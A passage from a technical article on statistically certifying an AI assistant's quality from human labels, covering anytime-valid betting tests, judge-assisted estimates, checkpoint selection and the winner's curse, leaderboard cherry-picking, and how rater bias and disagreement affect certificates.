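Being able to check the bound as labels arrive lowers it by a few points at first and by less later. But with a fixed stake of 0.5, the bound can't rise above about 0.87 however many labels arrive, because the stake is too large for candidate values close to 0.90. If the company expects to collect thousands of labels, it needs stakes that shrink over time. Waudby-Smith and Ramdas give rules for setting them from the earlier labels.

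The running bound also lets the company buy more labels after a single severe failure, which a fixed sample rules out. In a betting test of the claim that severe failures occur in fewer than 1% of answers, a stake suited to a true rate of 0.2% multiplies the money by 1.008 for each clean answer and by 0.2 for each failure. With no failures, the test passes after 373 labels. One failure adds about 200, bringing the total to about 574, roughly 100 more than the fixed sample of 473 that allows for one failure from the start.

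### Letting the judge into the game

Csillag, Struchiner and Goedert (2025), in *Prediction-Powered E-Values*, adapt the correction used in PPI to e-processes. The judge scores every answer, and a random draw sends each answer to the raters with a known probability $s$. The money changes after every answer, labelled or not, by the factor

$$1 + \lambda\left(J_i + (G_i - J_i)\frac{\xi_i}{s} - m\right),$$

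in the notation of active sampling, where $\xi_i$ is 1 for labelled answers and 0 for the rest. Because the correction is right on average, the guarantee holds for any judge, and the company may even retrain the judge between answers, as long as it settles each score and each labelling probability before seeing the label.

The stake must be small enough that the money never goes negative, even in the worst case, when the judge approves an answer that the raters reject. With $s$ = 10%, the correction counts tenfold, so the stake can be at most 0.10. With $s$ = 1%, the limit is 0.01.

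When the judge errs on 6% of answers and raters label a random 10%, the best stake is about 0.068. A judge's approval multiplies the money by only 1.014 if nobody checks it, and cuts the money to a third if raters overturn it. At a true reward of 0.90, the certificate takes about 670 judged answers on average, of which raters label 67, compared with 82 labels without the judge. This 18% saving is roughly half of what PPI saved on a fixed sample with the same judge, because the rare large losses force the gambler to stake less.

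Csillag and colleagues tested their method on diabetes surveys and satellite data about forests, not on language models. In the forest example, they monitored whether a classifier's error rate had risen above a limit, with labels on about 0.5% of the data. Their method raised an alarm much sooner than using the labels alone. Using uncorrected predictions raised one even sooner, but it was a false alarm because the error rate had not yet crossed the limit.

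### Deciding how far to trust the judge

A poor judge can slow the game down, and the company may not know at the start how good its judge is. *Adaptive Prediction-Powered AutoEval with Reliability and Efficiency Guarantees* (Park, Zecchin and Simeone, 2025) introduces R-AutoEval+, a method that adjusts how much it relies on the judge as results come in. It pairs each gold label with a few judge scores on other prompts and runs ten games side by side, each with a different weight on the judge, from 0 (labels alone) to 1 (plain PPI). It shifts the overall bet towards the games that have made the most money. In a simulation with a failure rate of 10%, the method settled on a weight of about 0.9 for a judge that was right 99% of the time, 0.5 for one that was right 90% of the time, and 0 for one that was right 70% of the time.

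Park and colleagues prove that this needs no more labels than either labels alone or plain PPI, but only when δ is very small. At δ = 0.05, the search can noticeably increase the number of labels needed. With the starting money spread evenly, the total is only guaranteed to be at least a tenth of what the best game has earned. If the judge turns out to be useless, the labels-only game may have to reach 200 units instead of 20, which takes 144 labels on average instead of 82 in the running example. Putting half of the starting money on the labels-only game lowers this worst case to about 100 labels.

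### Choosing which answers to label

The 2026 methods also choose which answers go to the raters. *CELEUS* samples answers from a fixed pool without repeats. At each step, it fills in the unlabelled items with scores from a small model, is more likely to select items where those scores are expected to be wrong, and corrects for the unequal chances of selection. The guarantee from its e-process applies to the average over the pool. To extend the claim to new prompts, *CELEUS* adds a margin from Hoeffding's inequality, which shrinks with a larger pool but not with more labels. For a pool of 10,000 answers, with half of a one-sided δ of 0.05 allotted to this margin, it is 1.4 points.

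*Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (Gao, Hu and colleagues, 2026) presents AAELI, a method that handles a stream of new items instead. AAELI uses earlier labels to learn which items' human labels are hard to predict, and requests labels for such items more often. In simulation, it needed about 10% fewer labels than choosing items at random. Choosing by the judges' uncertainty saved almost nothing, and choosing by disagreement among the judges was clearly worse than random.

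Zhou and colleagues test whether an update made a model better, worse or neither, within a tolerance. They explain why labelling rules designed for a fixed budget can fail here. Suppose the judge is 99% sure that only the new version answers a question correctly. The rule that minimises variance rarely labels such a question, so a surprising label would get an enormous weight. The gambler must bet little enough to survive that surprise, even if it never happens. In one simulated case, this rule needed 1,426 labels when the judge was 93.3% accurate and 2,743 when it was 99.9% accurate. Zhou and colleagues' method, SOLD, instead gives each question a minimum probability of being labelled, proportional to how far the question's result could fall below the judge's prediction.

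Hsu and Shekhar studied a fixed set of questions and found that uniform sampling sometimes beat their adaptive rules. This is another reason for a company with a few hundred labels to keep the labelling probability constant.

The methods differ in what their guarantees cover and in how they measure savings:

| Method | Guarantee covers | Reported result |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction-powered e-values, by Csillag and colleagues | New items from the same stream | Labels on 0.5% or 1% of the data; no test on language models |
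| R-AutoEval+, by Park and colleagues | New prompts from the same population | Smaller models or shorter prompts approved with the same labels |
| *CELEUS* | The pool, or new prompts with the extra margin | 3,156 to 5,840 labels, against 6,889 to 15,336 for betting without a judge |
| AAELI, by Gao and colleagues | New items from the same population | About 870 labels, against 1,100 for the best rival |
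| SOLD, by Zhou and colleagues | The pool only | On MMLU-Pro, uniform sampling needed 5.4 times as many labels without the judge and 1.4 times as many with it |

A pool guarantee is enough if the company only wants to know how the assistant did on the 10,000 answers it already has. To certify the assistant for future customers, the company needs the wider claim.

The figures for *CELEUS* and AAELI count the labels needed to reach an interval of a set width, 5 points and 10 points respectively. Hoeffding's bound for a fixed sample reaches those widths with 2,952 and 738 random labels, both fewer than in the table. It needs no judge and covers new prompts. So if the company wants a set precision, it should fix the sample size in advance rather than use a method that allows early stopping. Sequential methods are worth the extra labels when the aim is to clear a threshold, because the number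 of labels needed then depends on how far the assistant is from the threshold, which nobody knows beforehand.

The method in *Semi-Supervised Hypothesis Testing by Betting on Predictions* (Tenzer, Tolochinsky and Romano, 2026) doesn't suit a fine-tuned model. It bets directly on predicted labels for unlabelled items, and gains power even when the predictions are inaccurate. But for a test of average quality, it assumes that the judge scores good answers the same way as before, and bad answers too, so that only the mix of good and bad can change. Training against a similar judge can break that assumption, as with the spring calibration. The method also requires knowing how the data would look under the null hypothesis. If the company has to approximate this, the false-pass rate can rise by as much as the approximation error, which can grow with every batch.

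### Labels in the wrong order

Ville's inequality requires that, under the null hypothesis, the next label averages at most $m$ whatever the earlier labels were. Labeling the questions in random order ensures this. Suppose 80% of questions are routine and raters accept 90% of the answers to them, while 20% are hard and raters accept 40%. The true reward is 0.80, so a certificate for "more than 80%" would be false. If the first 200 labels all come from routine questions, the gambler's money grows as if the true reward were 0.90, and the company issues a false certificate about 95% of the time. A fixed-sample test avoids this problem because it computes the bound only after all the labels are in, so their order doesn't matter.

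This can happen even if nobody sorts the questions. The company may send out answers in random order and still get the marks for easy questions back within an hour and those for hard ones a week later. Updating the money as marks come back then has the same effect as labeling the easy questions first. The company should process the marks in the order in which it drew the answers, and wait for the slow ones. If it fixed the stake in advance, it can instead count each missing mark as a failure until the mark arrives. This can only understate the money, but the understatement can be large. At a stake of 0.625, counting five missing marks as failures divides the money by 32.

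Related questions also need to be handled as a group. Lindon updates his e-process only after a whole cluster of outcomes is complete. The company can likewise wait for all of one customer's marks and enter their average as a single label. This requires groups of equal size, as it does with several answers to one prompt.

### A model that changes in mid-test

The company has to reset the gambler's money to one unit whenever the model, the system prompt or the serving configuration changes. Suppose raters have accepted 54 of the first 60 answers, and the gambler has 9 units. The company then changes the system prompt, and the new version's true reward is exactly 0.80. If the gambler keeps the 9 units, the chance of reaching 20 is up to 9/20, or 45%, and a certificate issued at that point would be false for the version that customers get.

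A change in the judge is less serious. In prediction-powered e-values and SOLD, the judge may change between labels without affecting the error rate, because the human labels correct whichever scores were in use. *Who Drifted* (2026) proposes an e-process anchored to human labels that helps to tell whether a shift came from the system or the judge. A provider may also update a hosted model without telling the company, which then wouldn't know to reset the accumulated evidence. The company should therefore test frozen weights on its own servers if it can.

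## Choosing among checkpoints with the same labels

So far the company has had one model to certify, but training produces many. The training software saves a copy of the model, called a *checkpoint*, every few hundred steps. Overoptimisation can set in at any point, so the last checkpoint isn't necessarily the best. The obvious plan is to have raters mark answers from every checkpoint and release the checkpoint with the highest score.

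### The best of twenty equal checkpoints

Suppose there are twenty checkpoints, and raters would accept exactly 70% of the answers from each. The company buys 100 labels per checkpoint, all on different questions. Each score has a standard error of 4.6 points, so the twenty scores typically range from about 61% to 78%. On average, the highest score is 78.3%, which is about 8 points above the true rate because of chance alone.

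If the company then computes the exact binomial bound as though it had only ever tested the winner, the bound is above 0.70 whenever raters accepted 78 answers or more. For a checkpoint chosen in advance, that happens 4.8% of the time. For the best of twenty, it happens about 63% of the time. (Twenty looks at one model do less damage, because they share most of their labels.)

Statisticians call this the *winner's curse*. When the checkpoints differ in quality, the winner is probably better than the average checkpoint, but its score is still too high on average. In *When the Winner's Curse Protects*, Chen and Li (2026) repeatedly picked the best of three checkpoints on 256 test items and found that the winner's score overstated its accuracy by 1.3 to 3.3 points on average, depending on the task and model.

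*Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports that when people search for the best prompt and score it on the same items they used to choose it, the score is 1.0 to 3.1 points above a reference figure. That figure is a weighted average over all the shortlisted prompts, in which a prompt scoring 40% gets only 1.1 times the weight of one scoring 30%. Some of the excess therefore arises because the chosen prompt really is better than the others. Choosing on half the items and scoring on the other half gave figures 0.7 to 0.9 points lower than using all the items for both, and this difference is a better guide to how much of the excess was luck.

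### What it costs to allow for the choice

The simplest remedy is the *Bonferroni correction*, which divides δ by the number of candidates, *M*. If each of twenty bounds is wrong at most 0.25% of the time, the chance that any of them is wrong is at most 5%, so the company can pick any of the checkpoints. In Hoeffding's formula, 1/δ becomes 20/δ, which widens the margin at 100 labels from 0.122 to 0.173. The same ln *M* term appears in PAC-Bayes bounds when the test labels are used to choose the checkpoint. If the chosen checkpoint has 78 acceptances, the exact bound drops from 0.701 to 0.645.

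The margin grows slowly with the number of checkpoints, reaching 0.22 for 1,000. But bringing it back to 0.122 with twenty checkpoints takes 200 labels on each, or 4,000 in all. The correction also makes the margin wider than necessary when all the checkpoints answer the same questions, because they then share much of their sampling error. In that case, Arawjo prefers intervals for the paired differences between checkpoints, widened so that they hold jointly.

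It is usually cheaper to choose on one set of labels and certify on another. The company picks the winner from the first 2,000 labels, draws 100 new questions, and has raters mark only the winner's answers to them, for a total of 2,100 labels. The ordinary margin of 0.122 then applies. The winner's score will probably fall, in this example from 78% to 70% on average, but that drop is not a sign that something broke.

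A judge can choose the checkpoint for very little money, since the choice itself needs no guarantee. All 2,100 human labels can then go towards certifying that checkpoint, which would give a margin of 0.027. The judge may well favour an overoptimised checkpoint, but the bound from fresh human labels would then be low and still valid.

Repeated attempts raise the chance of a false pass, even with new labels each time. If the winner fails and the company tries the runner-up, then continues through twenty checkpoints that are all exactly at the threshold, that chance reaches 64%. A company that expects to retry can allocate half of δ to the first attempt, a quarter to the second, and so on. With 100 labels per attempt, the margin is 0.136 for the first attempt and 0.180 for the fifth.

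### Testing in a fixed order

*Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021) describes a way to test many candidates, each at the full δ. Its candidates are settings of a prediction algorithm, but the method works for any candidates that each have a valid test, including checkpoints. The company orders the checkpoints before seeing any labels, for instance from least to most optimised. It then tests each in turn against the pass threshold and stops at the first failure. Every checkpoint that passed is certified, and the company may ship any of them, including the one with the highest score.

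The procedure is called *fixed sequence testing*, and *Recommendation Systems with Distribution-Free Reliability Guarantees* (2022) credits it to Wiens in 2003. It needs no correction for the number of checkpoints, because the company can certify a checkpoint that is truly below the threshold only if the first such checkpoint in the order passes its test, which happens with probability at most δ. However, the company gets only a pass for each certified checkpoint, so it can't attach the winner's ordinary bound afterwards.

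Testing checkpoints from least to most optimised works well when the reference model already clears the threshold and the company wants to know how far training can go before quality drops below it. It works badly when the model needs training to reach the threshold. If the reference model is at 74% and the threshold is 75%, the earliest checkpoint will probably fail, and the company will then certify nothing. In that case, it should start from the checkpoint that looks best according to a judge or an earlier training run. Angelopoulos and colleagues also allow several starting points, with δ split among them.

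For twenty checkpoints with 100 labels each and a threshold of 75%, the exact binomial test gives these requirements:

| Method | Hoeffding margin | Acceptances needed out of 100 | Total labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction (invalid) | 0.122 | 83 | 2,000 |
| Bonferroni | 0.173 | 87 | 2,000 |
| New labels for the winner | 0.122 | 83 of the new 100 | 2,100 |
| Fixed order | 0.122 | 83 at every checkpoint up to the one shipped | up to 2,000 |
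| Fixed order, four starting points | 0.148 | 85 at every checkpoint from a starting point on | up to 2,000 |

A checkpoint with a true reward of 0.85 has a 76% chance of getting the 83 acceptances required by the fixed order and a 35% chance of getting the 87 required by Bonferroni. But in the fixed order, a checkpoint is certified only if all its predecessors also pass. If the first four checkpoints are all at 0.85 and answer different questions, the fourth has a 34% chance of certification, no better than with Bonferroni. So the order should be short, with a few widely spaced checkpoints.

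### When labels stop being held out

Every certificate so far assumes that the company chose the model, or at least the list of candidates, without using the labels that test it. If the company adds the 400 marks to the reward model's training data, the next round of training steers the model towards whatever pleased those raters on those questions. If it stops training when the marks peak, it has chosen the best of many checkpoints. Both steps, like editing the system prompt after reading the rejected answers, fit the model to its test questions, so the sample average is no longer a fair estimate for new customers.

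Dwork, Feldman and colleagues count all such decisions as reuse of the test set, even a check on whether to stop (*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, 2015). The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) recommends turning a used test set into a validation set, which developers may consult freely, and testing on a new test set.

This is less of a sacrifice than it sounds for open-ended answers, because each mark applies to one particular answer. A new checkpoint needs new marks anyway, and drawing new questions at the same time adds almost no work. Reuse is tempting mainly when stored labels can score any new model, as an answer key can.

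### Methods that allow reuse

For that situation, Dwork and colleagues propose an algorithm called Thresholdout. Developers never see the held-out set. When they submit a model, Thresholdout compares the model's average score on the training data with its average on the held-out data. It returns the training average if the two are close. Otherwise, it returns the held-out average with random noise added and deducts one unit from a fixed budget. The noise keeps the answers from depending much on any single item, so developers learn too little about the held-out set to overfit to it.

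The guarantee allows the number of queries to grow exponentially with the number of labels, but it is too weak to be useful at small scale. With a tolerance of 10 points and δ = 0.05, the constants in the theorem require more than a million labels for 20 queries, even with the smallest budget. Bonferroni with Hoeffding's bound needs 300 labels for 20 models fixed in advance.

Their other method, SparseValidate, releases only a pass or a fail, and this idea does help a small company. If developers learn only whether each checkpoint passed, and stop at the first pass, the history before every test is a string of failures. They could therefore have written down their whole sequence of attempts beforehand, so Bonferroni with δ/20 covers twenty attempts on the same questions, even though developers build each new model in response to the last failure. If they instead see every score to the nearest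 percent, there are 101<sup>19</sup> possible histories before the twentieth attempt. Allowing for all of them widens Hoeffding's margin at 100 labels to 0.67.

*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) proposes a compromise for prediction competitions. Its leaderboard shows a new score only if it beats the previous best by a set step, and otherwise repeats the old score. For 20 submissions and a total error of 10 points, the paper's theorem still requires tens of thousands of labels. But a simpler version, which sets the step with a rough significance test, did well in practice. Blum and Hardt attacked an ordinary leaderboard with 4,000 labels by submitting random guesses, keeping those that scored above 50% and combining them by majority vote. The leaderboard score rose well above 50%, although the combined guesses did no better than chance on other data. Under the same attack, the Ladder's scores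 showed only a small bias.

People may not overfit test sets this badly without trying. *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (2014), which began this line of research, cited the competition site Kaggle as clear evidence that they do. But *Rip van Winkle's Razor* (2021) cites a later study of about a hundred Kaggle competitions that found little sign of it. Image classifiers lost 3 to 15% of their accuracy on new versions of two famous test sets, but *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (2026) attributes most of that loss to differences between the old and new images.

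This should give the company little comfort. *Rip van Winkle's Razor* notes that such test sets typically have at least ten thousand items. At that size, the best score among twenty equally good checkpoints would be less than 1 point too high, compared with 8 points at 100 labels. Overfitting is also harder when each question has many possible answers, according to *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse* (2019), but pass/fail marks have only two.

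Reusing the selection labels is safe and saves money in one case, when the company has picked the best checkpoint on 256 questions, trains it further, and wants to know whether the update helped. Luck has inflated the old checkpoint's score, so the comparison usually makes the update look worse than it is. Chen and Li prove that an exact paired test, which counts how often each model wins when the two disagree, then passes a useless or harmful update at most 5% of the time. Because the old checkpoint's answers are already labeled, 256 new labels give 256 pairs instead of 128.

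In 112 earlier experiments where every update helped, the test that pools reused and fresh items accepted 99 updates, while a test using only fresh items accepted 86. In two later studies that mixed good and bad updates, neither test was clearly better. The proof requires that old and new answers be scored the same way, and that developers fix the recipe for the update before they see the selection marks, so the guarantee doesn't cover an update designed around the rejected answers.

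### Private variants on a public leaderboard

Chatbot Arena also publishes a ranking of language models based on its visitors' votes, which for a time was the best-known such ranking. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found that some developers had tested many private variants on Chatbot Arena and published only one. They counted 27 variants from Meta in the run-up to its Llama 4 release and 10 from Google. Several of the authors work at Cohere, which competes on the same leaderboard.

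To measure the benefit, they submitted two identical copies of one model. The copies scored 1069 and 1052, with four other models ranked between them. Two different variants of a larger model, both serious candidates for release, scored 1097 and 1059. Under the Elo formula, a 17-point lead predicts a 52% win rate and a 38-point lead predicts 55%. They also simulated testing more variants, but their figures are inconsistent. A summary gives a gain of about 100 points from 10 variants, while the main text gives about 50 points from 20.

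*Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, by the leaderboard's operator, LMArena, objects that the simulation used an arbitrary spread of scores. It estimates the bias at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and says the bias shrinks as new votes come in. It also notes that the identical copies' scores were within each other's margins of error, and maintains that any developer could test privately under a policy that has been public since March 2024.

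The overlapping margins don't answer the criticism, because a developer who publishes the higher score benefits from chance differences. If 27 identical models had margins of about 21 points either way, as the copies did, the highest score would be about 22 points too high on average. But LMArena is right that part of the gain from testing real variants is genuine, since picking the best of several different models usually yields a better model. The simulation combines this genuine gain with the gain from chance.

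In an earlier reply, LMArena stressed that it publishes only the score of the model a developer releases. Simon Willison, a software developer and blogger, was disappointed that the reply did not address the cherry-picking. LMArena has since promised that if a developer tested more than ten variants in parallel, it will mark scores as provisional until 2,000 fresh votes arrive. This comes close to certifying on new labels, but if the average still includes 2,000 old votes, about half the bias remains. Singh and colleagues want every score published, which would at least let readers count the candidates. A company's certificate should also state the number of candidates.

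### Rankings from votes collected adaptively

Leaderboards also use earlier votes to choose which models to compare next, and a company with many checkpoints might do the same to avoid wasting labels on weak ones. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (Sargent, Sun and colleagues, 2026) shows that this can distort the usual statistics. These rankings give each model a single strength score, but real preferences rarely fit one number, so the estimate depends on which other models it was compared with. If the system mostly pairs the leading models with each other, those comparisons dominate the fit, and collecting more votes doesn't correct the problem.

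Their method, PP-Rank, weights each vote by the inverse of the probability with which the system chose that pair, as active sampling does for single answers. It then adds a judge's predictions, corrected by the votes. They tested it on real answers from ten models, with a reward model standing in for the voters. In 90% of rounds, the system picked a pair from the current top five. Nominal 90% intervals for the difference between two models then had these coverage rates for the worst-covered pair:

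| Method | Worst coverage |
|---|---|
| Votes only, unweighted | 40% |
| PPI++, unweighted | 0% |
| Votes only, weighted | 88% |
| PP-Rank | 88% |

PPI++ did worse than the unweighted votes because its narrower intervals were centred on the wrong value.

Adaptive collection helps once the votes are weighted correctly. With 10,000 votes, uniform sampling correctly certified the best model in 38% of trials, and adaptive sampling aimed at identifying the best model did so in 52%. Adding the judge raised the figure to 74%. Real leaderboards are harder to certify. In October 2026, the true rank of the model listed first in Arena's mathematics ranking could have been anywhere from 1st to 29th.

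The guarantee holds for large samples and a stopping time fixed in advance, and it requires every pair to keep some minimum chance of selection. Sargent and colleagues prove that if human votes are noisy and a pair's chance of selection shrinks to zero, no well-behaved estimate of its win rate keeps the usual precision, even with a good judge. A company that only wants to release one checkpoint can avoid these restrictions by dropping weak candidates however it likes and certifying the remaining one on fresh labels.

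## What a human label measures when raters are biased or disagree

Fresh labels protect the company against an outdated judge and a checkpoint that scored well by chance, but every bound so far assumes the raters' labels are correct. Raters make mistakes, some are stricter than others, and reasonable people disagree about some answers. A larger sample solves only part of this problem.

### Which errors average out

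Let $V_i$ be the intended value of answer $i$, for example 1 if it solves the customer's problem and 0 if it doesn't. We can write rater $j$'s mark as

$$G_{ij} = V_i + b + a_j + e_{ij}.$$

The *shared bias* $b$ is the average amount by which marks from the whole population of possible raters exceed the intended value. The *leniency* $a_j$ is how much more generous rater $j$ is than the average rater. The term $e_{ij}$ covers everything else, including momentary slips and the rater's particular reaction to that answer. Over the whole population, $a_j$ and $e_{ij}$ each average zero.

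Suppose $J$ raters split $m$ answers equally, with one mark per answer. The variance of the average mark is then

$$\frac{\sigma_V^2 + \sigma_e^2}{m} + \frac{\sigma_a^2}{J}.$$

More answers shrink the first term, but shrinking the second requires more raters. The formula leaves out the shared bias, which shifts every average by the same amount, so adding answers or raters doesn't remove it.

With ten raters whose leniency has a standard deviation of 0.1, the second term alone gives a standard error of $0.1/\sqrt{10}$, or about 0.03, however many outputs they rate. Here is what that does to the company's certificate when raters accept 80% of answers (bell-curve approximation):

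| Raters | Marks from each | Standard error | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 40 | 0.037 | 0.739 |
| 10 | 4,000 | 0.032 | 0.748 |
| 40 | 10 | 0.025 | 0.759 |
| 400 | 1 | 0.020 | 0.767 |

The usual formula for 400 independent labels gives 0.020 however many people did the rating, which is right only in the last row. With ten raters, even 40,000 marks don't get the company over its threshold of 0.75. (The ten-rater bounds are still slightly too high, because ten people give only a rough estimate of how much leniency varies.)

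Collecting one mark from each of 400 randomly chosen raters also restores the guarantee, because the marks are then independent and the exact binomial bound of 0.764 holds for the whole rater population. With ten raters, the simple method that keeps the guarantee is to treat each rater's average as one independent score, which gives a Hoeffding bound of 0.41.

The company can avoid the second term by making a narrower claim. If it assigns each answer at random to one of its ten raters, the earlier bounds hold for those ten raters' average acceptance rate. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026), a tutorial on language-model raters, describes the same choice for a panel of three models and says evaluators should state whether their scores describe that panel or any capable rater. A customer who reads the certificate probably doesn't know the ten raters and will assume the wider claim.

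### How far apart raters are

Raters can differ widely in leniency. Zhang and Esposito (2026), in *Reliability of AI Agents*, studied an AI system that conducts job interviews, using 2,611 recordings that human reviewers scored between March and August. Two reviewers who scored the same batches differed by 0.79 standard deviations. The stricter one joined in May and scored about half of each later batch, which lowered the average by roughly 0.4 standard deviations and made the system appear not to improve. Adjusted for reviewer differences, its reliability had risen by 0.53 standard deviations. The company would have the same problem if it compared a June certificate with a December one after hiring new raters.

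The human ratings in *How many prompts, models, and runs?* show how a standard reliability figure can miss differences in leniency between raters. Trained raters scored how appropriate language learners' replies were. The variance was 0.871 between replies and 0.145 between raters, with a residual of 0.391. The tutorial gives a reliability of 0.69 for one rater, which is 0.871/(0.871 + 0.391). This leaves out the variance between raters because leniency doesn't change how a rater ranks the replies. But a certificate depends on the level of the scores, and with three raters, leniency alone would leave a standard error of 0.22 scale points.

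Differences in leniency between raters can also be negligible. In *Performance Evaluation of Large Language Models in Statistical Programming* (2025), three raters scored each attribute of models' code against a fixed rubric. The variance between raters was 0.0014, and the remaining variance was 2.8. A precise rubric probably helps reduce these differences, but three raters are too few to estimate reliably how much raters in general differ.

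### Averages, majorities and groups

Suppose 60% of potential raters would accept every answer the assistant gives, and the other 40% would reject every one because they dislike its chatty tone. The average mark is 0.6. If the company scores each answer by majority vote among all raters, every answer passes and the score is 1.0. Requiring unanimous acceptance gives 0. More data can't show which score is right, because all three correctly summarize the same opinions. The company has to choose a rule in its plan.

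A majority-vote rule also has to specify the panel size. If three new raters judge each answer, the majority accepts 65% of the time, and with nine it accepts 73%. If the same three people judge every answer, the score is either 1 or 0, depending on who they are.

The average would also be 0.6 if all raters accepted the same 60% of answers, but majority vote would then give 0.6 instead of 1.0. With a single mark per answer, each from a different rater, the company can't distinguish this case from the earlier one. So rating each answer once is efficient for certifying an average, but certifying what most raters would accept requires several ratings per answer.

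If raters disagree along a known division, such as between home users and IT staff, the company should report results for each group separately. A claim about one group needs its own bound, computed from the labels of a random sample of raters in that group.

### What pooled preferences leave out

When raters compare answers, the training method determines the rule for combining their judgments, so the choice of rule is easy to overlook. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term *hidden context* for anything that affects a rater's choice but isn't an input to the reward model, such as who the rater is. They prove that a standard reward model, given unlimited comparisons of randomly chosen pairs, ranks answers by *Borda count*, a score from a well-known voting rule. An answer's Borda count is the average probability that raters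 prefer it to the alternatives.

*Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) points out that Borda count can reject an answer that wins every direct comparison. Say 60% of raters rank three answers A, B, C and the other 40% rank them B, C, A. A beats B and C by 60 to 40, so its Borda count is 0.6. B loses to A by 40 to 60 but beats C every time, so its count is (0.4 + 1.0)/2 = 0.7. The reward model therefore gives B the highest score. Without C in the data, it would have scored A higher.

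Training on comparisons, like a win rate, ignores how much each win matters. In an example by Siththaranjan and colleagues, an assistant for college applicants learns from customers, most of whom are well off and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Suppose the information lowers the benefit by 0.05 units for 80% of users and raises it by 0.8 units for the other 20%. Including it raises the average benefit by 0.12 units but loses 80% of comparisons, so training removes it.

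The ranking matches average benefit if raters' deviations from the average are independent and follow the same distribution for every answer. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that without such a condition, no deterministic method can always recover the right order from comparisons alone, even with unlimited data. The 2026 review *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* reports the related result that identifying the hidden types of rater in a population requires rankings of at least three answers, not just pairwise choices.

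Rating instructions are a hidden context that the company controls. Siththaranjan and colleagues used a public dataset in which some raters had chosen the more helpful answer and others the less harmful one. They tested reward models on prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. A model trained only on the harmlessness choices preferred the harmful answer on 4% of these prompts, compared with 25% for a model trained on the pooled data. The figure fell to 13% when they trained a model to predict a range of scores and used the low end of that range. If the company changes its instructions during labelling, it should keep the labels from before and after the change separate.

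### When both marks are defensible

Sometimes a single rater can see a case for either mark, such as when an answer fixes the printer but skips a safety warning that the instructions don't mention. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) calls this *rating indeterminacy*. A *forced choice* makes the rater pick one option, while a *response set* lets the rater select every option that seems reasonable.

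*Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (2025) models how forced choices lose information. Each rater starts with a set of options they consider reasonable, may misreport that set, and then picks one option from it. Even if nobody makes errors, the forced choices reveal how common each set is only if the form has an option for every possible set. A yes/no form lacks an option for raters who consider both answers reasonable, and adding "both are reasonable" fixes this.

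When data exist only as forced choices, a sensitivity parameter β sets the assumed rate at which raters would also have endorsed an option they didn't pick. In a test on toxic comments, β ranged from 0 to 0.4. Claude Sonnet 3.5 was the judge whose decisions best matched people's when β was 0.2 or lower, and Mistral Small was the best match from 0.3. The final paper covers 11 rating tasks and 9 models, and finds that a judge chosen by forced-choice ratings can perform up to 31% worse than one chosen with response sets.

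The same idea applies to the company's certificate. If 80% of marks are acceptances, but a fraction β of the raters who gave them would also have considered a rejection reasonable, the share of firm acceptances is 0.80 × (1 − β). At β = 0.1 this is 72%, below the threshold. The company can estimate β by giving a random subset of raters the extra option.

### How steady individual marks are

If people mark the same answer differently on different occasions, part of $e_{ij}$ is instability within the rater. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, found an extreme example in PRISM, a dataset of people's ratings of chatbot answers on a 100-point scale. One annotator had scored an identical exchange, in which the user says "Hello" and the chatbot greets them back, as 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. This was one of 44 cases where someone's scores for identical content differed by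 at least 15 points. The researchers picked these cases because the scores differed, so the 44 don't show how common the problem is. Among all 683 pairs of very similar items that the same person had rated, 20% had scores at least 15 points apart.

In two studies, raters were moderately consistent when they labelled the same example again. In *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), two annotators labelled examples of a rhetorical device in research papers. On 80 hidden repeats, one gave the same label again 61 times and the other 67 times. For the harder task of naming techniques of social influence, *How Annotation Trains Annotators* (2026) measured people's agreement with their own earlier labels at 0.44 on average, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Agreement between different people was lower, at about 0.32.

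Some changes in a rater's judgment affect many labels at once. In the rhetoric study, one of the two annotators called 5.6% of recent examples annoying in one batch and 10.0% in another batch labelled on a different day, even though the items were in random order. Collecting more labels on the same day wouldn't average out such a shift. In *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026), the average run of identical labels grew from about 1.4 to as much as 1.9 over seven batches, and agreement fell most in the late batches. The paper interprets this as fatigue.

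Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, suggest that sustained stress at work could push many raters' preferences in the same direction. Averaging their labels wouldn't remove such a shift, so it would become part of $b$. They propose ways to test for this but haven't measured an effect. Spreading the work over many raters and days is an easy precaution against temporary shifts, though it wouldn't help if conditions were bad throughout.

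Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, tested whether people notice when someone changes their choice. Fifty participants chose between pairs of chatbot answers and then explained each choice. On 200 trials, the explanation page showed the answer they had rejected, labelled as their choice. Participants missed 91% of these swaps, and some praised the answer they had turned down. This suggests that many preferences were weak. But the 91% measures how often people missed a swap made after they had chosen, which doesn't happen in ordinary labelling, so it isn't an error rate for labels. The experiment also didn't ask people to choose again.

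When Ghafouri and colleagues discarded inconsistent raters from a set of ratings of harmful prompts, the majority verdict changed for 18.6% of prompts. The more consistent half of the raters had scored prompts 13 points more harmful on average. Consistent raters aren't necessarily more accurate, since a rater who scores every prompt 100 is perfectly consistent. Discarding raters also changes whose opinion the average represents, so the plan should set any exclusion rule before labelling starts.

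### Judges that look human-level

Disagreement among raters can also make a judge look better than it is. Researchers often measure how well a judge agrees with the pooled rating of several people, then compare that with how well two individuals agree. Suppose half the variance in a single rating reflects quality and half is individual noise. Two raters' scores then correlate at 0.50, but the scores of a judge exactly as noisy as one rater correlate at 0.65 with the average of six raters, because averaging removes most of the raters' noise.

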